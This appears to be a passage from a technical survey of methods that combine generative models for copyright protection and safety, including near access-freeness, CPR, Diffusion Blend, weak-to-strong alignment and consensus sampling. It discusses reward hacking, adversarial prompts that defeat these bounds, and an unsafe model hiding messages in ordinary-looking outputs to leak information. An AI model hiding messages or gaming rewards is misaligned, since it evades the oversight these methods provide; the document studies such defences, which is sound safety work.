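Each combination is 0.32 bits from the safe model by its own measure, and $2^{0.32}$ is 1.25. The minimum is 1.25 times as likely as the safe model to copy picture A. The geometric mean is about 560 times as likely, but its KL divergence is still only 0.32 bits because KL is an average and copies are too rare to affect it much. The same number of bits therefore guarantees much less protection against copying when the distance is measured by KL.

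For the minimum, $k$ is at most $-\log_2(1 - \text{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. TV is 0.2 here. The bound grows without limit as the models' overlap approaches zero.

CP-Δ needs the probability of each output, which a language model supplies one token at a time but a diffusion model does not. The second algorithm, CP-k, works with samples from a model $p$ trained on all the data:

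1. Generate an output $y$ from $p$.
2. Compute $\log_2(p(y)/q(y))$ for each of the safe models $q$.
3. Return $y$ if every result is at most $k$. Otherwise discard it and start again.

If a share $\nu$ of the outputs passes, the result is NAF with $k + \log_2(1/\nu)$ bits, and the algorithm needs $1/\nu$ attempts on average. For a diffusion model, each attempt requires a complete sampling run with many network calls, followed by further calls to the safe models. A strict $k$ may require many such runs for one image. The test also must use the probability of the whole denoising path, because the probability of the image alone is a sum over every path that could produce it. The resulting bound still holds for the image but may be much looser than necessary.

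Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and many copies of two other pictures, which made up about 2% of the data. The model reproduced both pictures. With $k = 500$, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the model's images, and none of 2,000 accepted samples was a copy. The bound on exact copying is useful even with a factor of $2^{500}$, because a safe model has to get 3,072 colour values right to reproduce a particular picture by accident. Vyas and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about $2^{-7680}$, and multiplying by $2^{501}$ still gives a bound below $2^{-7000}$.

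### Three ways to combine the predictions

In *CPR*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2024) aim to get the effect of CP-Δ in a single denoising run. The method is meant for users with private pictures that could improve the generated images but must not appear in them. The safe model is Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The second "model" is a version conditioned on retrieved pictures, not one trained on the private store. For each prompt, the system finds the closest private pictures, averages their CLIP embeddings, and gives the average to a variant of Stable Diffusion that accepts image embeddings. It then mixes the resulting score with the ordinary one for the text prompt:

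$$s_2 = w_0\, s_{\text{text}} + w_1\, s_{\text{pictures}}$$

An exact mixture would require the models' densities, so Golatkar and colleagues use fixed weights chosen by hand. An owner who wants a picture's influence removed only has to delete the picture from the store.

CPR has three ways to combine $s_2$ with the safe score $s_1$:

- **CPR-KL** averages the two scores at every step, aiming for the geometric mean. At each noise level it makes several small random moves, as in Du and colleagues' MCMC correction.
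- **CPR-Min** uses one model's prediction at each step, choosing the model with the larger error in predicting the noise. These errors, added up over all noise levels, determine the log-probability of an image, and a larger error means a lower probability. The choice is therefore meant to imitate the minimum of the two distributions.
- **CPR-Alt** alternates between the models, or uses the second one at some other regular interval.

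CPR-Alt avoids the doubled computation that averaging requires at each step. CPR-Min has to compare the two models' errors, so it seems to need both predictions, as averaging does.

With fixed weights that add up to 1, CPR-KL's average simplifies. The safe score $s_1$ is the text score, so

$$\tfrac12(s_1 + s_2) = \left(1 - \tfrac{w_1}{2}\right) s_{\text{text}} + \tfrac{w_1}{2}\, s_{\text{pictures}}$$

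This is the unprotected mixture with half the weight on the private pictures. Apart from the extra random moves, CPR-KL therefore protects the pictures by giving them less weight.

### The lemmas and their conditions

CPR's first lemma states that, under regularity conditions, CPR-KL's output is NAF in the KL sense, with

$$k = -2 \log_2 \sum_y \sqrt{q_1(y)\, q_2(y)}$$

The proof assumes that the number of steps grows without limit while the step size and the networks' errors shrink to zero. It also assumes that the scores change smoothly and that the distributions satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that small random moves spread quickly through the whole distribution. This spreading can be exponentially slow when a distribution consists of well-separated groups, as distributions of images may. Nobody can calculate this $k$ for a real diffusion model, because it depends on the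 missing probabilities.

The second lemma covers both switching methods and gives a bound in the stronger, maximum sense. Let $J$ be the set of steps at which the sampler uses the second model. The other steps follow the safe model exactly and add nothing to the log-ratio, so

$$k \le b \sum_{t \in J} \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the random noise that the sampler adds at step $t$, and $b$ is an upper limit on how much the two models' squared errors can differ. If $J$ is empty, the image comes entirely from the safe model. If it contains every step, there is no protection.

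However, no finite $b$ exists for the usual Gaussian noise. The ratio of two bell curves with the same width and different centres grows without limit in one direction, so a rare draw of noise can exceed any bound. The paper's alternative proof in continuous time also has a gap, because it uses a likelihood formula that holds for the best denoiser of one distribution and applies it to a denoiser patched together from two.

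A guarantee on the average log-ratio does survive. If the safe model expects the next state to be $\mu_1$ and the second model expects $\mu_2$, using the second model for that step adds an average of

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

When the two models' expected states are $\sigma_t$ apart, the step adds 0.72 bits of KL divergence, and 14 such steps add about 10. The latent for a 512-pixel image has 16,384 numbers, so the distance can reach $\sigma_t$ even if the models differ by less than 1% of $\sigma_t$ in each number. A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so the divergence is infinite wherever the models disagree.

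### What the experiments measured

Golatkar and colleagues used 2,000 attractive pictures from the COCO collection as the private store. They used TIFA, an automatic question-answering score on which higher is better, to measure how well images matched their prompts. The safe model scored 81.4.

| Method | 1 picture retrieved | 3 pictures | 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pictures only | 66.45 | 73.81 | 74.96 |
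| Unprotected mixture | 80.49 | 82.06 | 82.21 |
| CPR-KL | 83.16 | 82.67 | 82.78 |
| CPR-Min | 81.92 | 82.02 | 82.25 |
| CPR-Alt | 83.17 | 82.57 | 82.63 |

The best result, 83.17, came from simple alternation with one retrieved picture. CPR beat the unprotected mixture in eight of nine comparisons. Golatkar and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect, but CPR-KL also halves the weight on the pictures, so the unprotected mixture may have weighted them too heavily. A fairer comparison would tune that weight first.

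The protected images also had lower CLIP similarity to the retrieved pictures than unprotected images did. For a prompt about Big Ben, the protected images kept the tower but gave it a different design. CP-k, with $k = 1500$ and a model fine-tuned on the private pictures, took 5 to 10 times as long as CPR for the same level of protection.

That level is an estimate. Golatkar and colleagues list the lack of exact probabilities as a major limitation and use the largest log-ratio among their test images as an empirical $k$. Other images could exceed this value, especially if someone searches for prompts that raise the ratio.

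### From copying to harm

Suppose a safe model produces a harmful image once in a million attempts. A NAF bound of 10 bits allows the combined model to produce one up to 1,024 times as often, or about once in a thousand attempts. At 20 bits the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits how often harmful images appear.

The 500 and 1,500 bits in the image experiments would therefore be uninformative about harm. They can be meaningful for copying because a safe model has only a minute chance of reproducing one particular picture. Harmful images are a large and varied set, so the safe model's chance of producing one of them is much higher. A figure of 500 bits would be informative only if that chance were below one in $10^{150}$.

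In Vyas and colleagues' larger language model, the minimum version of CP-Δ had an average bound of 0.23 bits per token. At this rate, a 20-bit allowance runs out in under 90 tokens. For copying, the safe model's probability of reproducing a passage by accident falls with length faster than the bound grows, but the probability that a text is harmful need not fall with length.

A rate of one in a million is also optimistic for prompts that tend to elicit harmful images. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a 23% rate on I2P's sexual prompts. If it were the safe model, a bound of just over 2 bits would put no limit on how often the combined model could produce harmful images for those prompts.

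Taking the minimum of the two models' distributions can fail on an adversarial prompt. If the unsafe model's output for the prompt is entirely harmful, its overlap with the safe model's output is entirely harmful too. That overlap may be only a millionth of the safe model's output, but CP-Δ scales it up to a full distribution, so every image is harmful. The definition permits this because $k$ has risen to 20 bits for that prompt. CP-k with a small fixed threshold would reject nearly every image and might never finish, whereas CPR always returns an image after a fixed number of steps.

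*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a similar failure can occur with copyright. For a specially constructed training method, CP-Δ returns a protected work word for word when the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. The paper also proves that a model can satisfy NAF with an arbitrarily small $k$ and still let a user reconstruct its whole training set over many prompts, because the bound applies to each prompt separately. Even without a strategy, someone who makes 1,000 attempts at the one-in-a-thousand rate has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful image.

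Two of the practical objections Cohen collects, that the methods are expensive and that they need clean data, also apply to preventing harm. For copyright, the developer has to find every version of a protected work, which critics consider infeasible in the datasets used to train large models. Removing everything that could teach a model to produce a broad kind of harm is probably even harder. Cohen also cites the legal objection that it is no defence to claim one would have copied the work from somewhere else.

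### Can different networks share one run?

In CPR's switching methods, two networks take turns on the same unfinished image. Reynaud, Cechnicka and colleagues (2024), in *JVID*, alternate between an image model, for sharp frames, and a video model, for consistent motion. They trained the two separately, with the same type of noise and noise schedule, so that each could continue from the other's output. They add that this works only if both models can produce realistic states at each noise level. The sampler usually starts with a few steps of the video model alone.

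How much a switch costs in quality depends on when it happens. In *Denoising Diffusion Step-Aware Models*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a quarter of a 1,000-step run on CIFAR-10 to a tiny network and the rest to a large one:

| Steps given to the tiny network | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 3.71 |
| Noisiest quarter | 3.62 |
| Second quarter | 3.30 |
| Third quarter | 4.38 |
| Cleanest quarter | 10.61 |
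| All | 18.64 |

*T-Stitch* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on ImageNet. A network ten times faster than the large one could run the first 40% of steps without worsening FID. In the earliest steps, the outputs of the small and large networks had a cosine similarity of nearly 1. *T-Stitch* recommends pairing models trained on the same data, or at least similar data, but a safe model and an unsafe one would differ in the data that matters for safety.

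Some developers train separate networks for different noise levels from the start. *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (2022) divided the timesteps into equal blocks, each with its own expert. Wan2.2, Alibaba's open-weight video model, uses one expert for overall layout at high noise and another for details at low noise. The two have 27 billion parameters in total, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production*. *Phased DMD* (2025) ran a faster version of the high-noise expert alone for the first two of four steps. After those steps, the output already showed the video's structure and movement.

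*DUET* (2026) makes a video in two steps, using two experts with different training objectives. It finds that switching too early leaves the layout too blurry for the second expert to repair, while switching too late leaves little room for that expert to refine the details.

Compartmentalised diffusion models divide the work by data source instead of by noise level. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, train a separate model or add-on for each source and combine their scores:

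$$s = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i\, p_i(x_t)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\, p_j(x_t)}\; s_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is source $i$'s share of the data, and the fraction is the probability that the noisy state came from that source. A small classifier estimates this probability. The formula is exact at every noise level because adding noise to a mixture gives the mixture of the noised distributions.

The table compares the classifier's weights with two simpler methods, equal weights and choosing one model at random at each step. It gives the average FID over three collections (pets, birds and cars), each divided by class. A single model trained on all the data scored 5.93.

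| Number of models | Classifier weights | Equal weights | Random choice at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.73 | 6.73 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 6.48 | 8.29 | 6.73 |
| 8 | 6.54 | 19.20 | 8.36 |

Randomly switching between two models worked as well as the exact formula and needed only one model per step. With eight models, random switching was clearly worse than the exact formula, though far better than equal weights. Averaging a bird model with a car model produced distorted pictures containing parts of both birds and cars.

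If the owner of a data source withdraws it, the developer can delete the model trained on that source and leave the others alone. A developer could remove a harmful source in the same way, but this would remove only what that model had learned. In the text-to-image tests, every model was a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so anything harmful in the original would remain in all of them.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether switching between a safe and an unsafe model prevents harmful images. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that when a model generates an image from text, harmful content enters during the first few steps. This suggests an experiment worth trying, in which the safe model runs all the early steps. A small or heavily filtered model might handle those steps without much loss of quality, and a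 stronger model could then add the details. CPR-Alt would instead use the second model for half of the early steps. The approach looks less promising for editing an existing picture, where the same paper finds that harmful content keeps entering from the original picture for most of the run. Even in text-to-image generation, the second model still receives the user's prompt and could add something harmful later.

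The closest existing method is in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (2024). It runs two denoising branches, one with the user's prompt and one with a safer alternative, and blends their latents for a set number of timesteps. Unlike CPR, which switches between two models, it uses the same model for both branches. The best blending weights and number of blended steps may also differ between models, so a developer would have to tune them for each one.

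## Diffusion Blend and weak-to-strong transfer: mixing aligned and base models

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model so that its images score higher on a reward, a number that a separate program gives to each finished image. The reward can measure beauty, agreement with the prompt or, in principle, safety. Fine-tuning normally fixes how strongly the reward influences the model's images. But a developer who keeps the base model can run it alongside the aligned (fine-tuned) one and use the difference between their predictions to strengthen or weaken the alignment during sampling.

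### How two models encode a reward

A model that pursues only the reward tends to find images that score well without being what anyone wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

The best possible result is the reward-tilted distribution,

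$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective shows why: the objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, which is largest when $p = p^*$. A small $\beta$ means a light penalty and a strong tilt.

Rearranged, the same formula gives the reward, up to a constant, as $\beta \log(p^*/p_{\text{base}})$. The two models together therefore encode the reward, and nobody needs the original scoring program to use it. Raising their ratio to a power $\lambda$ changes the reward's strength:

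$$p_{\text{base}} \left(\frac{p^*}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\lambda} \propto\; p_{\text{base}}\, e^{\lambda r/\beta}$$

This is what training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have aimed for. In terms of scores, the sampler uses

$$s = s_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{aligned}} - s_{\text{base}})$$

which is classifier-free guidance with the base model in place of the empty prompt. A weight of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the aligned model, and anything higher extrapolates beyond it.

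Suppose a safety reward gives 1 to safe images and 0 to harmful ones, and $\beta = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 1$, safe images become $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to harmful ones. The table shows the harmful share for an ordinary prompt and an adversarial one:

| Blending weight $\lambda$ | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 87% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 72% |
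| 2 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.004% | 0.6% |

An alignment that looks adequate on ordinary prompts can leave most adversarial ones harmful, and no finite weight brings either share to zero.

*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks, with 70% of values around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5. The reward was $0.1x$ and $\beta$ was 0.3. By the formula, the share around 2.5 should rise to 70% at $\lambda = 1$ and 93% at $\lambda = 2$. The samples closely matched the predicted curves at several weights.

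In practice, fine-tuning may not reach the tilted distribution. The KL divergence between two image distributions is hard to compute, so training code usually adds up the divergences at each denoising step instead. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that using this sum biases the result. The starting noise always comes from the same Gaussian distribution, so fine-tuning can change which images a starting noise leads to, but it cannot make promising starting noises more common. Using a particular noise schedule during fine-tuning removes the bias. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), the bias is largest in flow matching, where a deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into a single image.

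### Diffusion Blend: several rewards at once

*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each reward and lets the user choose the balance afterwards. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the sampler uses the weighted sum of the fine-tuned models' scores, $\sum_i w_i s_i$, to approximate the score of a model trained on the combined reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$. A second version blends one aligned model with the base model, as above.

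Both versions carry the usual error of adding scores at noisy steps. The correct score for a tilt of strength $\lambda$ is

$$s_{\text{base}} + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t\right]$$

where the average covers all the images that the noisy state might become. Taking the exponential after the average instead of before it would turn the second term into $\lambda\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)/\beta \mid x_t]$, which is proportional to the reward, so the predictions of differently tuned models could simply be added. Cheng and colleagues bound the error from this swap. It shrinks towards the end of sampling, when the outcome becomes predictable, and may become large when $\beta$ is very small.

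For a yes-or-no safety reward, the error can be calculated. Let $\pi$ be the probability, given the noisy state, that the base model's finished image will be harmful. Both the correct rule and the blend push in the direction that lowers $\pi$, but with different strengths. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$:

| $\pi$ | Correct strength | Strength of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.7 |
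| 50% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 14.6 | 9.7 |
| 99% | 34.9 | 12.0 |

Doubling the alignment this way pushes nearly safe states too hard and clearly harmful ones too weakly, much as a fixed negative prompt does.

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two rewards, ImageReward for agreement with the prompt and VILA for beauty. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested on 1,000 similar ones. These are the results when both rewards have equal weight:

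| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| Model retrained on the combined reward | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, random switching | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Averaging the two models' weights | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |
| Search with 20 candidates | 0.30 | −0.04 | 185.3 |
| Following the rewards' gradients | −0.08 | 0.14 | 121.6 |

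Diffusion Blend's two scores average 0.24, the same as the retrained model's. It fell slightly short of retraining when the weights were 20% and 80%. Random switching avoids the doubled computation by picking one of the tuned models at each step, with probabilities equal to the weights. Cheng and colleagues prove that it gives the same distribution as blending when the steps are infinitely small. Random switching cannot extrapolate, because a probability cannot be negative.

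A test with conflicting rewards is closer to the safety problem, since a safety reward and a prompt-following reward conflict on a harmful request. Fine-tuning only for small image files raised the file-size reward from −0.09 to 1.52 but cut the VILA aesthetic score from 0.48 to −0.40. An equal blend with the model tuned for aesthetics scored 1.00 on file size and 0.18 on VILA, while averaging the two models' weights scored 0.30 and 0.02. The evidence from a larger model is limited, because the test on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) used a single prompt, "an orange colored sandwich".

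Because the weights add up to 1, every added reward dilutes the others. In the earlier example, blending the safety-tuned model equally with one tuned for an unrelated aesthetic reward would halve the safety tilt and raise the harmful share on ordinary prompts from 1.5% to 3.9%. A developer could keep the safety weight at 1 and give the base model a negative weight to keep the total at 1, but the sampler would then be extrapolating.

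### DeRaDiff: resetting the strength of alignment

Choosing $\beta$ by trial and error requires a separate fine-tuning run for each value, and each run took about 336 GPU-hours for SDXL in the *DeRaDiff* experiments (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). *DeRaDiff* fine-tunes once and approximates other values of $\beta$ by changing $\lambda$. A search over five values then takes one run instead of five, but generating each image requires running two models.

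At each step, both models describe the next state as a bell curve. DeRaDiff raises the base model's curve to the power $1-\lambda$ and the aligned model's to the power $\lambda$, and multiplies them. The result is another bell curve, and when the two variances are equal its mean is

$$\mu = (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\mu_{\text{aligned}}$$

This is exact for a single step, but over a whole run it has the same error as adding scores. Weights above 1 cannot make the variance invalid when both models use the same sampler, because the models then have the same variance. The artefacts that Manujith and colleagues saw at high weights therefore more likely come from extrapolating the means than from invalid variance, which they warn is possible.

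They aligned SDXL with human preference data at six values of $\beta$, then compared DeRaDiff with the separately trained models on 500 prompts. PickScore, a model of which images people prefer, gave these averages when DeRaDiff started from the model trained at $\beta = 2000$:

| $\beta$ to imitate | Model trained at that $\beta$ | DeRaDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
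| 5,000 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

For weights between 0 and 1, the average error across all starting models was 0.15% of the mean score. This makes the method look better than it is, because the trained models' scores hardly differ. The unmodified $\beta = 2000$ model scored 0.2313, which was closer to the target at $\beta = 8000$ than DeRaDiff's score. Scores on a second preference measure, HPS, varied more, and blending helped there. At $\beta = 10{,}000$, the target was 0.2903, DeRaDiff scored 0.2897 and the unmodified model scored 0.2921.

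A more demanding test compared whole batches of images. Blending a badly reward-hacked model, trained at $\beta = 250$, with the base model reduced its FID against the $\beta = 2000$ model's images from 73.0 to 50.7. For a mildly affected model, FID fell only from 50.0 to 48.4. With 1,000 prompts, even two batches from the same model would have an FID well above zero, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap reflects a real difference between the models. Blending with the base model would weaken a safety alignment in the same way it weakens a harmful one.

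### Carrying alignment from a small model to a large one

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, take the difference between a small model's two versions and add it to the prediction of a larger model that nobody has tuned for the reward:

$$v = v_{\text{large}} + \lambda\,(v_{\text{small, aligned}} - v_{\text{small}})$$

The models must share text encoders as well as the usual image encoding and noise schedule. The subtraction cancels what the small models have in common, including their weaknesses, and leaves the change that alignment made.

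Xie and colleagues prove that the formula applies the small pair's tilt exactly to one random sampling step of the large model. Over a whole run, the result is approximate for two reasons. Multiplying noised distributions introduces its familiar error, and the small pair's difference reflects the rewards of the images that the small model would make from the current noisy state, which may differ from those the large model would make. The second problem matters for safety because larger models can do more. If the small model cannot draw a recognisable private person, its alignment training is unlikely to have discouraged such pictures, so the difference may do almost nothing to stop the large model from drawing them.

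Tests covered image and video models. The last column estimates computing cost relative to the large model alone, assuming that cost is proportional to the number of parameters:

| Small pair → model receiving the alignment | Measure | Before | After | Small aligned model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium → Large, PickScore reward | HPS | 0.307 | 0.336 | 0.332 | 1.6× |
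| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium → Large, GenEval reward | GenEval | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.6× |
| FLUX.1-dev → FLUX.1-Krea, HPS reward | HPS | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.346 | 3× |
| Wan-Fun 1.3B → 14B (video), HPS reward | HPS | 0.229 | 0.284 | 0.278 | 1.2× |

GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. Accuracy on positions rose from 0.28 to 0.91, so the small model's skill at placing objects transferred to the large model, which had lacked it. The overhead is not small for the two FLUX models, because they are the same size.

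Most scores rose and then fell as the weight $\lambda$ increased, with preference and GenEval scores peaking at about 2 to 4. At high weights, the PickScore pair produced gaudy colours and the GenEval pair put objects on plain white backgrounds, changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Xie and colleagues describe the benefit as a higher success rate across prompts, with no guarantee for any single image.

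### Preference scores and safety claims

None of the three papers tested a safety reward. The rewards measured beauty, human preference, agreement with the prompt, legible text and file size. The results show that blending can change an average score, but safety claims are usually about rare failures, and a higher average could come entirely from images that were already harmless. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) notes that standard methods target the reward-tilted distribution without explicitly optimising the average result in the worst few percent of cases.

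A safety reward would also miss some harmful images, and a higher weight cannot fix this. Suppose 10% of the base model's images are harmful and the detector behind the reward misses a tenth of those. The missed images receive the full reward for being safe. As $\lambda$ increases, the detected harm disappears, but the missed harm rises from 1% to 1.1% of all images.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study the problem in language models and in models that answer questions about pictures. They choose the weights of the combined models by checking a small sample of outputs against a trusted measure. Combining models helps less when their errors are correlated. In their simplest case, $m$ equally good models whose errors have correlation $\eta$ are equivalent to $m/(1+\eta(m-1))$ independent ones, so ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer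 than two. Several safety-tuned copies of one base model, trained with similar detectors, might well have errors that correlated.

To support a safety claim, a developer would have to measure attack success rates at the weight in use, because a result at $\lambda = 1$ is weak evidence for safety at $\lambda = 0.5$. Whoever runs the sampler chooses that weight, and setting it to zero returns the unaligned base model. Blending also requires both models, so a developer who releases a blend can't keep the base model private, as they could if they released only an aligned model.

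## Consensus sampling: outputs that several models would produce

Diffusion Blend and CPR both assume that the developer knows which model is safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) drops that assumption. An operator has $k$ models and believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, but doesn't know which. The paper's algorithm, consensus sampling, tends to return an output only if enough of the models would produce it with similar probability. Otherwise it abstains, returning nothing.

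Consensus sampling is motivated by harms that nobody can detect by examining the output alone, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw hidden in a long computer program. A detector such as NudeNet is useless against such harms. However, the model that hid the message gives its picture a much higher probability than the other models do, and an algorithm that compares these probabilities can detect the discrepancy.

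### Mixtures and medians

The simplest way to combine the models is to pick one at random for each request. The risk of this mixture, meaning its probability of producing a harmful output, is the average of the models' risks. If one model in three always produces harmful outputs, the mixture does so at least a third of the time, however safe the other two are.

Taking the median works much better. For each possible output, take the middle one of the three probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to one. In this example, models 1 and 2 are safe and model 3 is not:

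| Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mixture | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 80% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Garden | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 99.5% |
| Forest | 0% | 80% | 0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Harmful picture | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 33.4% | 0.5% |

Model 3 cannot push a median above the larger of the two safe probabilities or below the smaller one. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound for any set $S$ of safe models that forms a majority:

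$$p_{\text{med}}(U) \le \frac{1}{\Delta} \sum_{i \in S} p_i(U), \qquad \Delta = \sum_y \min_{i \in S} p_i(y)$$

Here $U$ is the set of harmful outputs and $\Delta$ is the overlap of the safe models, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. In the example, the overlap is 0.2 and the bound is 1%.

The minimum, which CP-Δ uses, would fail here, as it does on adversarial prompts, because the harmful picture is the only one that all three models can produce.

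Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median. Its bound also depends on how much the safe models overlap, which the operator cannot calculate without knowing which models are safe.

### The algorithm and its bound

Consensus sampling keeps the idea behind the median but needs only two abilities from each model: to produce a sample, and to compute the probability of any given output. The operator chooses $s$ and a number of rounds $R$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

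1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under every model, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Return $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If step 3 did not return $y$, discard it and start a new round.
5. After $R$ unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

In the example with $s = 2$, the two smallest probabilities for the garden are 0% and 19.9%, which average 9.95%. The average of all three is 13.3%, so the algorithm accepts a garden 75% of the time. It never accepts a beach or a forest, since two of the three models give each zero probability. These pictures are harmless, but only one model would make each, and that model might have been the unsafe one. For the harmful picture, the two averages are 0.1% and 33.4%, so the algorithm accepts it 0.3% of the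 time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. The proof is short. Write $g(y)$ for the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities of $y$. A round draws $y$ with a probability equal to the average over all $k$ models and accepts it with $g(y)$ divided by that same average. The average cancels, so one round returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$, and $R$ rounds return it with probability at most $R\,g(y)$. Adding this up over the harmful outputs gives

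$$q(U) \le R \sum_{y \in U} g(y) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in S^*} p_i(U)$$

where $S^*$ is the set of the $s$ models with the lowest total risk. The last step holds because, for any single output, the $s$ smallest probabilities cannot add up to more than the probabilities from any particular $s$ models.

With $R = 10$, the bound in the example is 10 × 0.1% = 1%, and the actual risk is 0.65%. The bound holds for every prompt and every set of outputs, so nobody has to define harm. It also holds no matter how the other $k - s$ models behave.

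Near access-freeness gives a similar bound with $2^k$ in place of $R$ (there, $k$ is a number of bits), so $R = 10$ corresponds to 3.3 bits. But when the models disagree, CP-Δ's number of bits grows, whereas consensus sampling keeps $R$ fixed and abstains more often.

By the same argument, an unsafe model can use hidden messages to pass on at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response beyond what the safe models would reveal, or about 3.5 bits at $R = 10$. A random 16-digit number holds about 53 bits, so this limit only guarantees that leaking one would take at least 16 responses.

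### How often it abstains

Let $Z$ be the sum of $g(y)$ over all outputs, which is the chance that one round returns something. The algorithm then abstains with probability exactly $(1-Z)^R$. Unsafe models can lower $Z$ by giving zero probability to everything the safe models produce. But when the safe models are a majority, they guarantee a minimum. With three models and $s = 2$, the second-smallest of the three probabilities is never below the smaller of the two safe ones, so $Z \ge \Delta/2$ and

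$$\Pr[\text{abstain}] \le \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{2}\right)^R$$

An overlap of 0.2, as in the example, gives $0.9^R$:

| Rounds $R$ | Abstention, at most | Risk, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 35% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 2.0% |
| 44 | 1% | 4.4% |

The risk column overstates the risk for large $R$. Harmful pictures make up just under 1% of what the algorithm returns in this example, so the risk stays below 1% however many rounds it runs. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other sampler can improve both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk factor at once.

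The general bound replaces $\Delta/2$ with the overlap of the best-matching $k - s + 1$ safe models, divided by $s$. If four of five models are safe, only two of the four need to have high overlap. If the safe models are not a majority, the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe models can force the algorithm to abstain every time.

Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. With an overlap of 0.001 and a third model that shares nothing with the safe pair, the algorithm abstains 99.5% of the time after ten rounds, and reducing this to 35% would take about 2,100 rounds. Longer outputs reduce overlap because small differences between models, such as in punctuation, can accumulate. Kalai and colleagues think this problem may be less severe for good language models because they adapt to the preceding text. A model that rarely uses a certain style of punctuation may still continue it once it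 has appeared. They also suggest multiplying the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1, which saves much computation but multiplies the risk bound by the same factor.

### Tests on images and text

The image experiment in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* used 30 prompts and three sources, one of which hid a message in its pictures. The mixture returned an unsafe picture 33% of the time (95% confidence interval 19 to 51%), and consensus sampling returned none (0 to 11%). Abstention fell from 37% (22 to 54%) at $R = 1$ to zero (0 to 11%) at $R = 4$. These intervals, calculated with each prompt as one trial, are wide.

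This was an easy test. An abstention rate of 37% after one round means that $Z$ averaged about 0.63, so the sources agreed far more than separately trained models usually would. A hidden message also produces exactly the discrepancy in probability that the algorithm measures, whereas a violent picture that all three sources were likely to draw would produce none. Moreover, the image generator produced image tokens in sequence, as a language model produces words, rather than by diffusion, so multiplying the token probabilities gave the exact probability of each picture.

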